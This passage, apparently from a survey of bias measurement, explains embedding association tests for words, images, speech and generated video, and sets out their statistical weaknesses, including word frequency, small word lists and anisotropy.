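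A pixel has no meaning comparable to a word's, so the test needs a vector for the whole picture. Steed and Caliskan used the vectors that worked best for recognising objects. For iGPT, they averaged the vectors across all positions at the 20th of its 48 layers. They expected these vectors to contain stereotypes as well, because stereotyped photographs tend to include particular objects, such as sports equipment in photographs of men. The vectors iGPT uses to predict the next pixel contained very little significant bias.

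iGPT still produced stereotyped pictures. Steed and Caliskan gave it ten artificial faces cropped at the neck and had it complete each picture eight times. It added a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of the pictures of women, and a suit or other work clothes in 42.5% of the pictures of men.

Pictures are harder to use than words because a photograph of a woman also includes her clothes, her pose, the background and the lighting, all of which can affect its vector. Suppose the test photographs of men show suits, and those for "career" show offices full of people in suits. The two sets would have similar vectors even if the model had learned nothing about gender. If the suits were in the training photographs instead, the model might have learned to associate men with offices, which is what the test is supposed to detect. A high score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

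Abstract attributes pose another problem because they can't be photographed directly. When Steed and Caliskan searched Google Images for pleasantness, they mostly got cartoons and pictures of the word. So they used words that volunteers had rated for pleasantness and for how easily each brought an image to mind, and collected pictures of things such as sunsets, rainbows and morgues. One of the pleasant words was "wedding", and wedding pictures usually contain people. If White people appear in more of the wedding photographs a model learns from, the model might place White faces close to "pleasant" for that reason.

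To limit such effects, Steed and Caliskan collected several pictures for each word, chose plain backgrounds where they could, and used only family pictures with equal numbers of men and women. They also reused the IAT's pictures where these existed. They stated that the method still assumes the pictures represent the intended category rather than another that looks similar.

Eight of the 15 tests showed significant bias in the expected direction in at least one of the two models, but only two tests reached a p-value below 0.05 in both. In one of these, pictures of men were closer to career pictures than pictures of women were, with a d of 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2. In the other, pictures of Arab Muslims were further from pleasant pictures than pictures of other people were. The two models' results differed sharply on other tests. For light and dark skin, d was 1.26 for iGPT and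 −0.19 for SimCLRv2.

iGPT's score on the race test depended heavily on the pictures used. With six images of each group from the IAT, the score was −0.62, which is not significant and leans towards African Americans being closer to "pleasant". With 40 newly collected images of each group, the score was 1.16, a highly significant result in the opposite direction, with White people closer to "pleasant". The larger set gives the test more power, but it also contains different photographs, so the change may not be entirely due to sample size.

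In another result that ran against the usual stereotypes, pictures of Black men were closer to career pictures than pictures of White men were (d = 0.89). Steed and Caliskan suggested that this was because the web has few photographs of Black men with attributes that are not stereotypically male. The clothes in the pictures they collected could also explain the result.

Steed and Caliskan checked for false alarms by shuffling the flower, insect, pleasant and unpleasant pictures into random sets 1,000 times. About 10% of the shuffles gave a p-value below 0.1 and about 1% gave one below 0.01, the rates expected by chance. Shuffling also spreads any shared backgrounds or clothes evenly across the sets, so it can't show whether those features produced the original score. Testing an untrained network is a stricter check, because the network has had no chance to learn stereotypes.

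### A picture and a word together

Some models read a picture and a piece of text at the same time, so their vector for "lawyer" depends on the picture beside it. Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, developed Grounded-WEAT for two of these models, VisualBERT and ViLBERT. ("Grounded" means that the model connects language to something it can see.)

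Ross and colleagues explain the method with the words "man", "woman", "lawyer" and "teacher". A text-only model has one vector for each word. When words are paired with pictures, "lawyer" has one vector with a photograph of a male lawyer (Lₘ) and another with a photograph of a female lawyer (L_w). "Teacher" likewise has Tₘ and T_w, while "man" and "woman" are paired with pictures of a man and a woman. The team used these vectors to ask three questions, where s is the same difference in mean cosines as in WEAT.

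1. **Is the joint model biased overall?** Mix all the pictures: s(man, {Lₘ, L_w}, {Tₘ, T_w}) − s(woman, {Lₘ, L_w}, {Tₘ, T_w}).
2. **Does the bias survive pictures that contradict it?** Compare each gender only with pictures of that gender in both jobs: s(man, Lₘ, Tₘ) − s(woman, L_w, T_w).
3. **How much does the picture matter?** Keep the words and swap the pictures: ½ × (|s(man, Lₘ, Tₘ) − s(man, L_w, T_w)| + |s(woman, L_w, T_w) − s(woman, Lₘ, Tₘ)|).

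Suppose "man" leans towards "lawyer" by 0.06 beside pictures of men and 0.05 beside pictures of women, while "woman" leans towards "teacher", with scores of −0.03 beside pictures of men and −0.04 beside pictures of women. The first calculation averages each word's scores over the pictures and gives 0.055 − (−0.035) = 0.09. The second pairs each word with matching pictures and gives 0.06 − (−0.04) = 0.10. The third compares each word with itself across the two sets of pictures and gives only 0.01, a difference that only the pictures can account for. In this example the bias comes almost entirely from language.

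Ross and colleagues found much the same in the real models. Showing a model a woman in a job it associated with men mostly did not remove the association, and language contributed much more to the scores than vision did. The third calculation takes absolute values, so chance differences between two sets of photographs push it above zero. That would exaggerate the role of vision, which strengthens the finding that language contributed more.

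The models had biases at least as large as those in text-only models. When the team used vectors for single words and mixed all the pictures, the association between gender and occupation had an effect size (d) of 0.91 in VisualBERT and 1.80 in ViLBERT. The scores again depended on the choice of vector. In VisualBERT, the career and family score was 1.05 with the vector for a whole sentence, but −0.08 with the vector for a single word taken from within a sentence.

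The method needs photographs of every combination of group and attribute, which were hard to find. Ross and colleagues first tried two standard collections of captioned images but found too few pictures of some groups to fill most of the tests. They took most of their 10,228 images from Google Images instead. The calculations treat photographs of male and female lawyers as differing only in gender, although they may also differ in age, clothing or the type of office.

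### Faces in CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP model has separate encoders for images and text. It was trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the internet, and the training moves each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Anyone can then calculate the cosine between a photograph's vector and a phrase's vector, and some image search systems rank their results this way.

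CLIP makes abstract attributes much easier to test, since a researcher can compare a face directly with the word "pleasant" instead of looking for a picture of pleasantness. The comparison assumes that cosines between pictures and texts can be treated like cosines between words, even though CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space.

Researchers have also used standardised photographs of faces, which keep background, pose and lighting the same from person to person. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) summarises two findings from this research. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found that image-text models associate being American with being White, and Wolfe and colleagues (2023) found that the models reproduce the sexual objectification of women. Other researchers have compared pictures of different groups with loaded words such as "terrorist"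 and "CEO".

Standardised photographs make it much less likely that the background, such as an office or a beach, explains the score. But they can't remove differences that often accompany group membership, such as hairstyle or make-up. They also look unlike most photographs on the web, so a model may give different results for ordinary pictures of the same people.

### Speech

*Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* (Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT), which uses recordings instead of words. The targets are clips of speakers from different groups. The attributes are clips of emotional speech, so a happy-sounding voice replaces the word "pleasant".

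A speech model produces a series of vectors as a recording plays. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) describes one way to reduce these to a single vector, by averaging over time within each layer and then combining the layers. The speakers in the study came from an archive of accents and were grouped by gender, age and nationality.

SpEAT assumes that a positive tone of voice represents pleasantness in general. But people often speak at a higher pitch when they are happy, and women's voices are higher on average, so a model could place women closer to "pleasant" because of pitch alone. Comparing the models with simpler measurements of sound helps address this. According to a survey of the field, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), speech models amplify biases of gender, age and nationality compared with classic acoustic features. This suggests that differences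 in sound don't fully explain the models' biases, although it doesn't show that the models encode an attitude towards the speakers.

### Generated images

The tests so far examine a model's own vectors, but many image generators are easier to study through the pictures they produce. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Text-to-Image Association Test, which examines the pictures produced by Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator.

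In one study, researchers generated images from a neutral prompt, such as "A photo of a child studying astronomy". They then generated two more sets, replacing "child" with masculine words in one and feminine words in the other. They used CLIP's image encoder to convert each image to a vector and measured whether the neutral images were closer to the masculine or the feminine ones. To test for pleasantness, they added pleasant or unpleasant words to the prompt.

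This method gives each target its own attribute pictures. It compares a neutral picture of an astronomer with pictures of male and female astronomers, so the telescope appears in both the male and female pictures and its effect mostly cancels out. However, the researcher has to accept whatever the image generator produces as a "pleasant" portrait.

Wang and colleagues ran eight tests. Flowers were closer to "pleasant" than insects were (d = 1.49), straight people were closer to "pleasant" than gay people were (1.11), and careers were closer to "male" than family was (0.64). The differences between musical instruments and weapons (0.53) and between European American and African American names (0.32) were not significant. The skin-tone test gave a significant result opposite to the one found in people, with dark skin closer to "pleasant" (−1.24). These effect sizes are not on the same scale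 as WEAT's because Wang and colleagues divide by a pooled standard deviation, as Cohen's d normally does.

They also compared the bias in the generated images with the bias in the prompts. For "computer programmer", the difference in cosine between male and female was −0.004 for the prompts and 0.019 for the images. They called this amplification, which assumes that a cosine difference indicates the same amount of bias when measured between texts as between images.

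### Generated video

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to video in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*. They typed prompts by hand into Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and downloaded 3,660 videos in 122 sets of 30. They wrote most prompts for people in the form "A video of the face of a doctor on a gray background" to minimize clothing, scenery and movement.

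Sun and colleagues took a frame every quarter of a second from each five-second video, used CLIP to turn the 20 frames into vectors, and averaged them. The Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) then compares these averages the way WEAT compares words. An average does not depend on the order of the frames, so the test can't detect a bias in what people do over time. Sun and colleagues argue that averaging is good enough for simple videos with little movement.

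A positive score in the table means that the first group is closer to the pleasant videos.

| First group | Second group | d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments | Weapons | 1.18 |
| European American names | African American names | 1.04 |
| Female terms | Male terms | 0.98 |
| European Americans | African Americans | 1.13 |
| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 |
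| European American women | European American men | 1.15 |
| African American women | European American men | 1.35 |
| African American women | European American women | 0.24 |

All the comparisons between people described by race or gender were significant except the one between Black and White women (p = 0.35). The test therefore found a racial difference between men but not between women, which the single score of 1.13 for race does not show.

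Sora also generated the pleasant and unpleasant videos, from prompts such as "A video of love" and "A video of murder". Many of these videos probably contain people. If Sora tended to show White couples for "love", White faces would look closer to "pleasant" partly because the pleasant videos had White faces too.

#### Jobs and awards

Sun and colleagues used a single-category version of the test on videos of 17 occupations to measure whether each occupation's videos were closer to men or women, and to European Americans or African Americans. They compared the scores with 2024 US workforce statistics. The gender scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the percentage of men in each job, and the race scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the percentage of White workers.

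Videos of all five jobs the team classed as Black-associated, such as janitor and bus driver, were still closer to European Americans, with an average d of 0.27. The average for the five White-associated jobs was 0.93. White people hold most of the jobs in each of these occupations, so a positive score could match the real workforce. The correlations show that Sora's videos follow the order of the occupations, but not whether they exaggerate the differences.

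They did the same for the six Nobel prizes and the Turing Award in computer science. The correlations were 0.88 with the share of male winners and 0.99 with the share of winners who are not Black. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests mostly on the prizes for peace and literature, which have 12 and four Black winners. Of the other five awards, four have no Black winners and one has a single Black winner.

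#### Asking Sora to avoid stereotypes

Sun and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompts: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." A second version replaced "output" with "response". Both versions moved the videos towards women and Black people, whichever way the original videos leaned.

This reduced the bias in jobs associated with men and White people, bringing their scores close to zero. But the videos of nurses and elementary school teachers, which already leaned towards women, moved further that way. Scores for janitors, postal workers and security guards moved from the European American side to the African American side. The score for the Nobel Peace Prize moved further towards women, from −0.10 to −0.23 with one version and −0.26 with the other. Sun and colleagues concluded that such instructions can shift stereotypes without removing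 them.

### Whose associations does the test measure?

Sun and colleagues had no access to Sora's internal vectors, so they computed every cosine in VEAT from CLIP's vectors. T2IAT also uses CLIP for every cosine between images. If CLIP places White faces closer to pleasant scenes, a generator could portray Black and White people in the same way and still get a high bias score. This is a serious possibility, since researchers have found social biases in CLIP with the same kind of test.

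Researchers could estimate CLIP's share by running the test on standardised photographs of real people and comparing the result with the score for generated pictures. Neither team reports doing this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may add its own biases. Both teams rely mainly on human ratings to support their measurements.

Wang and colleagues asked three students to look at 20 neutral images for each concept and choose the attribute that fitted better. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the students' choices and the T2IAT results was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The students chose "male" for 75% of the science images and 30% of the arts images, a gap of 45 percentage points. They chose it for 75% of the career images and 40% of the family images, a gap of 35 points. T2IAT found a significant gender bias for careers and family but none for science and arts,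 even though the students' gap was larger for science and arts.

For VEAT, people counted how many individuals in each set of job and award videos looked male and how many looked European American. In sets with a significant bias, the majority they counted matched the direction of the CLIP score. The team also generated 30 videos with more realistic prompts, such as a librarian putting a book back on a shelf, and three people rated each one. These ratings largely agreed with the original results.

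The restriction to significant results leaves out cases where the test misses a bias. Raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos of doctors, yet the gender score was almost exactly balanced, at −0.04. Sun and colleagues attribute the near-zero score to clothing and other visual details associated with the job. When they replaced the general videos of men and women with videos of male and female doctors, the score rose above 0.8. Counting the men and women in the doctor videos would have revealed the imbalance without using embeddings.

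The scores of 1.13 and 1.07 concern pleasantness, which the human counts of who appears in a video do not cover. To support the scores, Sun and colleagues chose ten subjects from OASIS, a set of images rated by people for pleasantness, and had Sora generate videos of them. The VEAT scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratings. However, five of the subjects were very pleasant, such as lakes and rainbows, and five were very unpleasant, such as war and rubbish dumps, so a test that could only separate pleasant from unpleasant would also get a high correlation. Within the unpleasant group, the scores followed the ratings poorly. People rated tumours and war almost equally unpleasant, at 1.40 and 1.39, but their VEAT scores were −0.23 and −0.93.

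None of the ten subjects was a social group, and the raters had judged photographs from OASIS, not Sora's videos. Sun and colleagues did not ask anyone how pleasant the generated faces looked, so their human ratings can't show how much of the racial and gender difference in pleasantness comes from Sora and how much from CLIP.

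## Can the test report bias where there is none?

It can. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst argued in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They proved that a neutral word can seem associated with an attribute because of how often people use the attribute words, and that a test with a single word in each target set always gives the largest possible effect size. Word frequency is the more serious problem in practice, because researchers rarely run the test on single words.

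### Word frequency

In the proof about frequency, "door" counts as neutral between "male" and "female" if the training text links it equally strongly with both. For word2vec, the strength of a link is how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. If the vectors reproduce these statistics exactly, which is an idealisation, a neutral "door" has the same dot product with "male" as with "female".

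But WEAT uses cosines, which divide the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Suppose the vector for "door" has length 2, its dot product with each of two attribute words is 2, and the attribute vectors have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are then 0.25 and 0.2, even though the dot products are equal.

- "door" and the word of length 4: 2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25
- "door" and the word of length 5: 2 / (2 × 5) = 0.20

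"Door" gets an association of 0.05 although it is neutral. The squared length of a word's vector rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so the attribute vectors will differ in length whenever one word is more common than the other. (If the dot product were zero, both cosines would be zero and the lengths wouldn't matter.)

Comparing two target sets may not remove the error. Another neutral word of length 2, with dot products of 1 instead of 2, would have cosines of 0.125 and 0.10, and an association of 0.025. If one target set had words like "door" and the other had words like this one, d would be positive even though every word was neutral.

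Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the problem often goes unnoticed in tests of gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. They see less reason to expect pleasant and unpleasant words to be similarly matched in frequency.

Even gendered words can differ widely in frequency. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted 11.8 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia and 3.5 million of "she". To test whether this imbalance affects bias scores, they shuffled all the words in Wikipedia into a random order five times and trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on the results. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but removes its meaningful neighbours, so no word can have a real association with either gender.

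They scored each word with the male and female terms from the 2017 tests. Common words still leaned male on average, and strongly so above about 10,000 occurrences. With GloVe, rare words leaned female. These are clear false positives, but they concern the associations of single words, not d.

Vector length is only part of the cause. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, rescaled their vectors to length 1 and found that the main differences between them still followed word frequency, so frequency affects the vectors' directions too. They also tried 78 combinations of training settings on shuffled text, and similarity depended on frequency in all of them. (Anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions, is another possible distortion, which *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* tries to correct.)

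In another experiment, the team left Wikipedia's word order alone but deleted random sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000. "She" stayed almost as common as before. The remaining sentences used "he" in much the same ways, yet the gender scores of other words changed a great deal. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess". Repeating the experiment with "African" and "European", and with "rich" and "poor", gave similar results. Each group had only one word, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be with a list of eight.

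Word frequency should have little net effect on d if the words in both target sets are about equally common, but names from different ethnic groups often differ in frequency. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, ran a racial WEAT on Twitter posts from 214 US metropolitan areas. Areas with higher anti-Black scores had higher average anti-Black bias on the IAT (a correlation of 0.23), but also lower racial resentment (−0.19) and less opposition to affirmative action (−0.23), which weakens the IAT result as evidence for the test.

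All these links lost statistical significance once the team controlled for how often Black names appeared in each area's posts relative to White names. The link with the IAT fell to 0.06. According to the team, this is because people use positive words more often than negative ones, and word vectors tend to group common words together and rare words together. Where few Black people live, posts rarely mention Black names, so those names end up closer to unpleasant words.

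Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the scores were only a noisy measure of how rare the names were. This goes slightly beyond their regressions, which show only that the scores added no significant information beyond name frequency, but it fits the results from shuffled text. The racial tests of 2017 could have the same problem if the African American names were rarer in the web crawl.

One way to avoid the problem is to count how often words occur together instead of comparing their vectors. Such a measure showed no clear dependence on frequency in the shuffled text. However, it misses associations between words that share neighbours but rarely occur together.

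Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a different measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It is a word's dot product with the difference between two attribute vectors, divided by the length of that difference. For "door", this is (2 − 2) divided by that length, which is 0. They also estimated what RIPA would be if the vectors matched the text perfectly. "Nurse" was closer to women in the Wikipedia text, and more so in the word2vec vectors trained on it, so its association isn't simply a false positive. A random sample of 200 neutral words was no more gendered in the vectors than in the text.

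### One word in each target set

With one word in each target set, there are only two associations, s₁ and s₂. Each lies half the difference between them from their average, so the standard deviation is also half the difference:

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

The size of the difference cancels out. When Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "dog" and "cat" on "womanly" and "manly", the test statistic S was only 0.001, but d was still 2. (With the sample version of the standard deviation, d would be 1.41 or −1.41.)

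They used such tests to argue that a researcher could get almost any result by choosing suitable attribute words. The table shows their results for "door" compared with "curtain".

| Attribute words | S | d | p | Outcome for "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0.0 | More male |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0.0 | More female |

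They describe the results with a p-value of 0 as highly significant, but two words allow only two arrangements. WEAT counts only arrangements with a larger S than the real one. If the real S is positive, the other arrangement has a negative S, so the count is zero out of two. If the real S is negative, the count is one out of two, or 0.5. Counting the real arrangement as well would raise these p-values to 0.5 and 1, so no test of two words could be significant. The "inconclusive" result depends only on the order of the two words, since swapping "girlish" and "boyish" would give a d of 2 and a p-value of 0.

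Tests of normal size don't behave like this. The 2017 tests had 6 to 32 words in each target set, and *RPAM* requires at least eight. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 job postings in each set.

The typical size of d by chance depends only on the number of target words. If N words are split into two equal sets in every possible way, and d is calculated with the sample standard deviation, the standard deviation of the resulting d values is 2/√N. That is 1.41 for one word in each set, 0.5 for eight and 0.25 for 32. With eight words in each set, a d of 0.5 is therefore unremarkable, but the 1.81 that Caliskan and colleagues found for careers and family is more than three standard deviations from zero. That result is very unlikely to come from a chance division of the names, although word frequency or a poor choice of words could still contribute.

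### The choice of words

In the "door" example, the test statistic itself changes direction when "masculine" and "feminine" replace "man" and "woman", a problem that does not depend on d or p. Longer word lists should average out some of these oddities, but results can still depend on which list a researcher picks.

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 papers on measuring bias. They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained vectors on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close several published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. Some lists showed a large difference between the genres and others showed none.

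Some word lists produce an association through the words chosen for them. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so women would be close to it almost by definition. A list of unpleasant words included "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer". If newspapers often report on poverty in a community, its members' names could lie near "poverty" without anyone having written unpleasantly about them. The association would be real, but it would be wrong to interpret it as dislike.

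The permutation test can't detect this problem because it only rearranges words already on the lists. A better check is to repeat the test with other lists for the same concept.

Repeating the test with the same lists is less informative. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 sets of vectors for each combination of text and algorithm, changing only the random starting numbers. Most gender scores were consistent across sets, and the eight words in each of six lists from the 2017 tests mostly gave consistent results. Different rules for calculating a gender score often gave inconsistent results. Consistent scores can still be wrong, since an error caused by word frequency would reappear in every run.

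### Averages that hide variation

WEAT averages each target word's cosines before it compares the groups. Suppose one name has a cosine of 0.10 with each of four pleasant words, while another has cosines of 0.50, 0.20, −0.10 and −0.20. Both names average 0.10, and the rest of the calculation treats them as identical.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) argue in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* that this creates false confidence. They simulated a test with eight words in each set, drawing every cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) at random from the same distribution, so there was no bias to find. They picked out an unusual case, with an effect size of 1.27 and a p-value of 0.0086. When they analysed the individual distances instead of the averages, the two target sets differed in their distance from one attribute set by an estimated 0.005 to 0.061. The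 difference for the other attribute set was not significant.

The difference is small for such a high effect size, but the example doesn't show that false alarms are common. A p-value of 0.0086 means that fewer than 1% of splits gave such an extreme result, and Steed and Caliskan's shuffled pictures also produced false alarms at about the expected rate. More importantly, the p-value doesn't reflect how much the result might change with other attribute words.

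Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak prefer a Bayesian model, which starts with a broad assumption about the likely distances and updates it using the data. For each target word, they sorted the attribute words into four kinds: stereotypes of the word's own group, stereotypes of other groups, words about people in general, and neutral words. The model estimates the average distance to each kind, overall and for each target word, with a range of plausible values.

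They applied it to word vectors trained on Google News and Reddit, and to GloVe vectors. In all three, words for a religion were not systematically closer to stereotypes of that religion than to stereotypes of other religions. In the Reddit vectors, gendered words were about 0.6 from both male and female stereotypes, and about 0.9 from neutral words and words about people. Gendered words were therefore close to gender stereotypes in general, but not clearly closer to those of their own gender.

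Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that short word lists usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias. However, their model also found only very small differences between associated and neutral words in the test of flowers and insects, even though it is uncontroversial that people like flowers. If the method barely detects this association, its weak results for religion are poor evidence that there is no bias. The neutral words are still a useful addition because they provide a baseline, which WEAT lacks.

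### What should a bias score be able to do?

Schröder and colleagues approached the problem more formally by setting two requirements for any bias score based on cosines. The first, comparability, is that the highest and lowest possible scores must not depend on the attribute words. The second, trustworthiness, is that a score may take the value that means "no bias" only if every target word is equally close to all the attribute sets.

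A single word's association, s, is trustworthy, but its values can't be compared across different pairs of attribute sets. The largest possible value depends on how far apart the two sets are, so an association of 0.05 could be large with one pair and small with another.

Effect sizes (d) can be compared, but they are not a trustworthy measure of bias. Suppose one target set contains "engineer", with an association of 0.06 with men, and "nurse", with −0.06. The other contains "plumber", with 0.06, and "librarian", with −0.06. Both sets average zero, so d is 0 even though each of the four jobs leans towards one gender.

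Trustworthiness is a strict requirement, because almost no real word is exactly as close to one set as to another. A d of zero is also correct when the question is whether the two sets of jobs differ. But to tell whether any of the jobs is gendered, a researcher needs the four separate associations, so it makes sense to publish them alongside d.

Schröder and colleagues also tested job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. With a shorter selection of titles, the stereotypically male and female jobs separated more clearly, but d was lower. They recommend WEAT for confirming that a bias exists, but not for measuring its size.

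### An untrained vision network

He, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection*, ran iEAT, the image version of the test, on an untrained vision network with random weights. The test still gave significant results for body weight (d = 1.83), skin tone (1.53) and race (1.14).

Even with random weights, a network's vectors probably retain some information about a picture's brightness, colours and layout. If the pleasant pictures are brighter than the unpleasant ones, photographs of lighter skin could be closer to the pleasant pictures for that reason alone. He and colleagues also point out that the test normally has fewer than ten pictures in each category, so a few unusual pictures could have a large effect. They conclude that the results cast doubt on the test's validity.

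A significant score is not sufficient evidence that a network learned a bias from its training, because an untrained network can also produce one. In the test of race, the untrained network's score was significant, but the score of a network trained to detect objects in ordinary photographs was not (p = 0.65). Trained networks may still learn biases. In the test of Arab Muslims, the untrained network's score of 0.45 was not significant (p = 0.16), but the trained network scored 0.76 (p = 0.048).

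Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one wouldn't isolate what the network learned about social groups, because training also teaches a network to recognise objects, such as the suits in the pictures of men and of careers. He and colleagues also report results for only one randomly initialised network, so they don't show how much the scores vary between sets of random weights.

This problem affects static word vectors less. A picture has colours and shapes before any training, but a random vector for "tulip" is unrelated to a random vector for "happy", so an untrained word model should give a d near zero, apart from chance.

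### When a score near zero hides a bias

The test can also miss a bias that does exist, for example when the word lists are small. With eight words in each target set, d has to reach roughly 0.8 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the test could easily miss a moderate association. With 32 words in each set, the threshold is about 0.4.

Because the permutation test is one-sided, it can also miss an association in the unexpected direction. In He and colleagues' untrained network, the test of flowers and insects gave a d of −0.95, nearly one standard deviation in that direction, but the p-value was 1.00.

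Word frequency can hide an association as well as create one. If a common word has a female association in the text, the male lean from its frequency could cancel that association out. The score is also relative, so it is zero when two groups are equally close to "violent".

A bias may also involve words that aren't on the lists. Some methods try to remove gender from word vectors by subtracting the direction that separates pairs such as "man" and "woman". Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under the idealised conditions of their frequency proof, this makes other words neutral between the listed pairs. The guarantee doesn't cover unlisted pairs such as "policeman" and "policewoman", so a test that uses only the listed pairs could give zero while other gender associations remain. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this is why other researchers could still sort words by gender after such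 a correction.

Schröder and colleagues say that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but can't prove that there is none. May and colleagues concluded the same about their sentence test. To argue that a model has no meaningful bias, a researcher would need to decide how large a bias would matter, then show with several word lists that the plausible range of values excludes a bias that large.

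## Can scores be compared across models, layers and media?

Scores usually cannot be compared directly across models, layers or media. If one model has an effect size of 1.2 and another has 0.6, the gap could reflect a difference in bias, in how the two models arrange their vectors, or both. Many models crowd their vectors into a narrow range of directions, which researchers call anisotropy. The score also depends on which layer the vectors come from, how the model was trained, and whether the test compares pictures with other pictures or with words.

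### How unrelated words come to look alike

Suppose a model places "tulip" at (1, 0) and "engine" at (0, 1). The vectors are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. Now add a third entry of 10 to both:

- "tulip" (1, 0, 10) and "engine" (0, 1, 10): 100 / 101 = 0.99

Even two opposite vectors, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), would have a cosine of 0.98 after the same addition. Cosines that could range from −1 to 1 now fall between 0.98 and 1.

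Compressing the cosines this way doesn't necessarily change the effect size d. If all the vectors start with length 1, each cosine c becomes (c + 100) / 101. The association scores then all shrink by the same factor, so d stays the same.

But real vectors differ in length. If "motor" starts at (0, 5), it is also unrelated to "tulip", but after the addition their cosine is 0.89. "Tulip" now looks 0.10 closer to "engine" than to "motor", although it was unrelated to both. When this distortion affects one target set more than the other, d changes too.

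### A few dimensions can decide the result

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the problem to "rogue dimensions". A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution. In two late layers of XLNet, one of the 768-dimensional language models they studied, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine between random words.

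A rogue dimension with a large, nearly constant value raises all the cosines, as the 10 did above. If its value varies widely, it determines which words look alike. For example, (1, 0, 20) and (1, 0, −20) have the same first two entries, but their cosine is about −1. The cosine of (1, 0, 20) and (0, 1, 20) is about 1, although their first two entries have nothing in common.

To test for the second effect, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dimensions that contributed most and recalculated the cosines of 500,000 word pairs. After one dimension was deleted from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones. After three were deleted from GPT-2's last layer, they explained 23%. Deleting one dimension from static word vectors hardly changed the cosines, and the new ones still explained over 98% of the variation for both word2vec and GloVe.

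The models' predictions depend much less on these dimensions than similarity scores do. Setting the dimensions to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, though the gap between their effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. The rogue dimensions mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in a text. This complicates bias tests that feed a model one word at a time, because every word is then in first position. In most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine between words in that position was above 0.99.

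Timkey and van Schijndel suggest a simple correction called standardisation. It subtracts each dimension's average and divides the result by that dimension's standard deviation, so that no dimension is much larger or more variable than the rest. In almost every layer of every model, this brought the cosines closer to people's ratings of how similar words are.

### Does a cosine have a fixed meaning?

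Stretching a dimension of the embeddings can change their cosine similarities without changing the model's output. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a simple kind of recommendation system, which predicts whether a user will like a film from the dot product of the user's vector and the film's vector.

Two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first entry of every film by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user by 3 leaves all the dot products the same, so the system makes the same recommendations. But the films are now at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. Dividing the films' first entries by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 instead gives −0.8. In an extreme case, a choice of scale makes every film completely dissimilar to every other.

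The proof covers linear models trained with one common penalty on large values. Another common penalty fixes the scale and gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but they did not prove it. Word2vec also learns two sets of vectors through their dot products, so it plausibly has the problem too. Its cosines can't be entirely arbitrary, though, because they agree fairly well with human ratings. One remedy is to train a model on cosines, as OpenAI did with CLIP.

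Word frequency also interferes with comparisons. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression in which the cosine between words used in the same sense fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of frequency.

### What whitening does to the ten original tests

In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, published in August 2026, Ono, Ross and Saiki reran the ten word tests of 2017 on seven models, before and after a correction called whitening. It goes further than standardisation because it also removes correlations between dimensions:

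1. Collect a large sample of the model's vectors and subtract their average, μ, from each.
2. Find the directions in which the sample varies most and least, and measure the variance in each.
3. Divide each vector's position along each direction by the square root of that variance.
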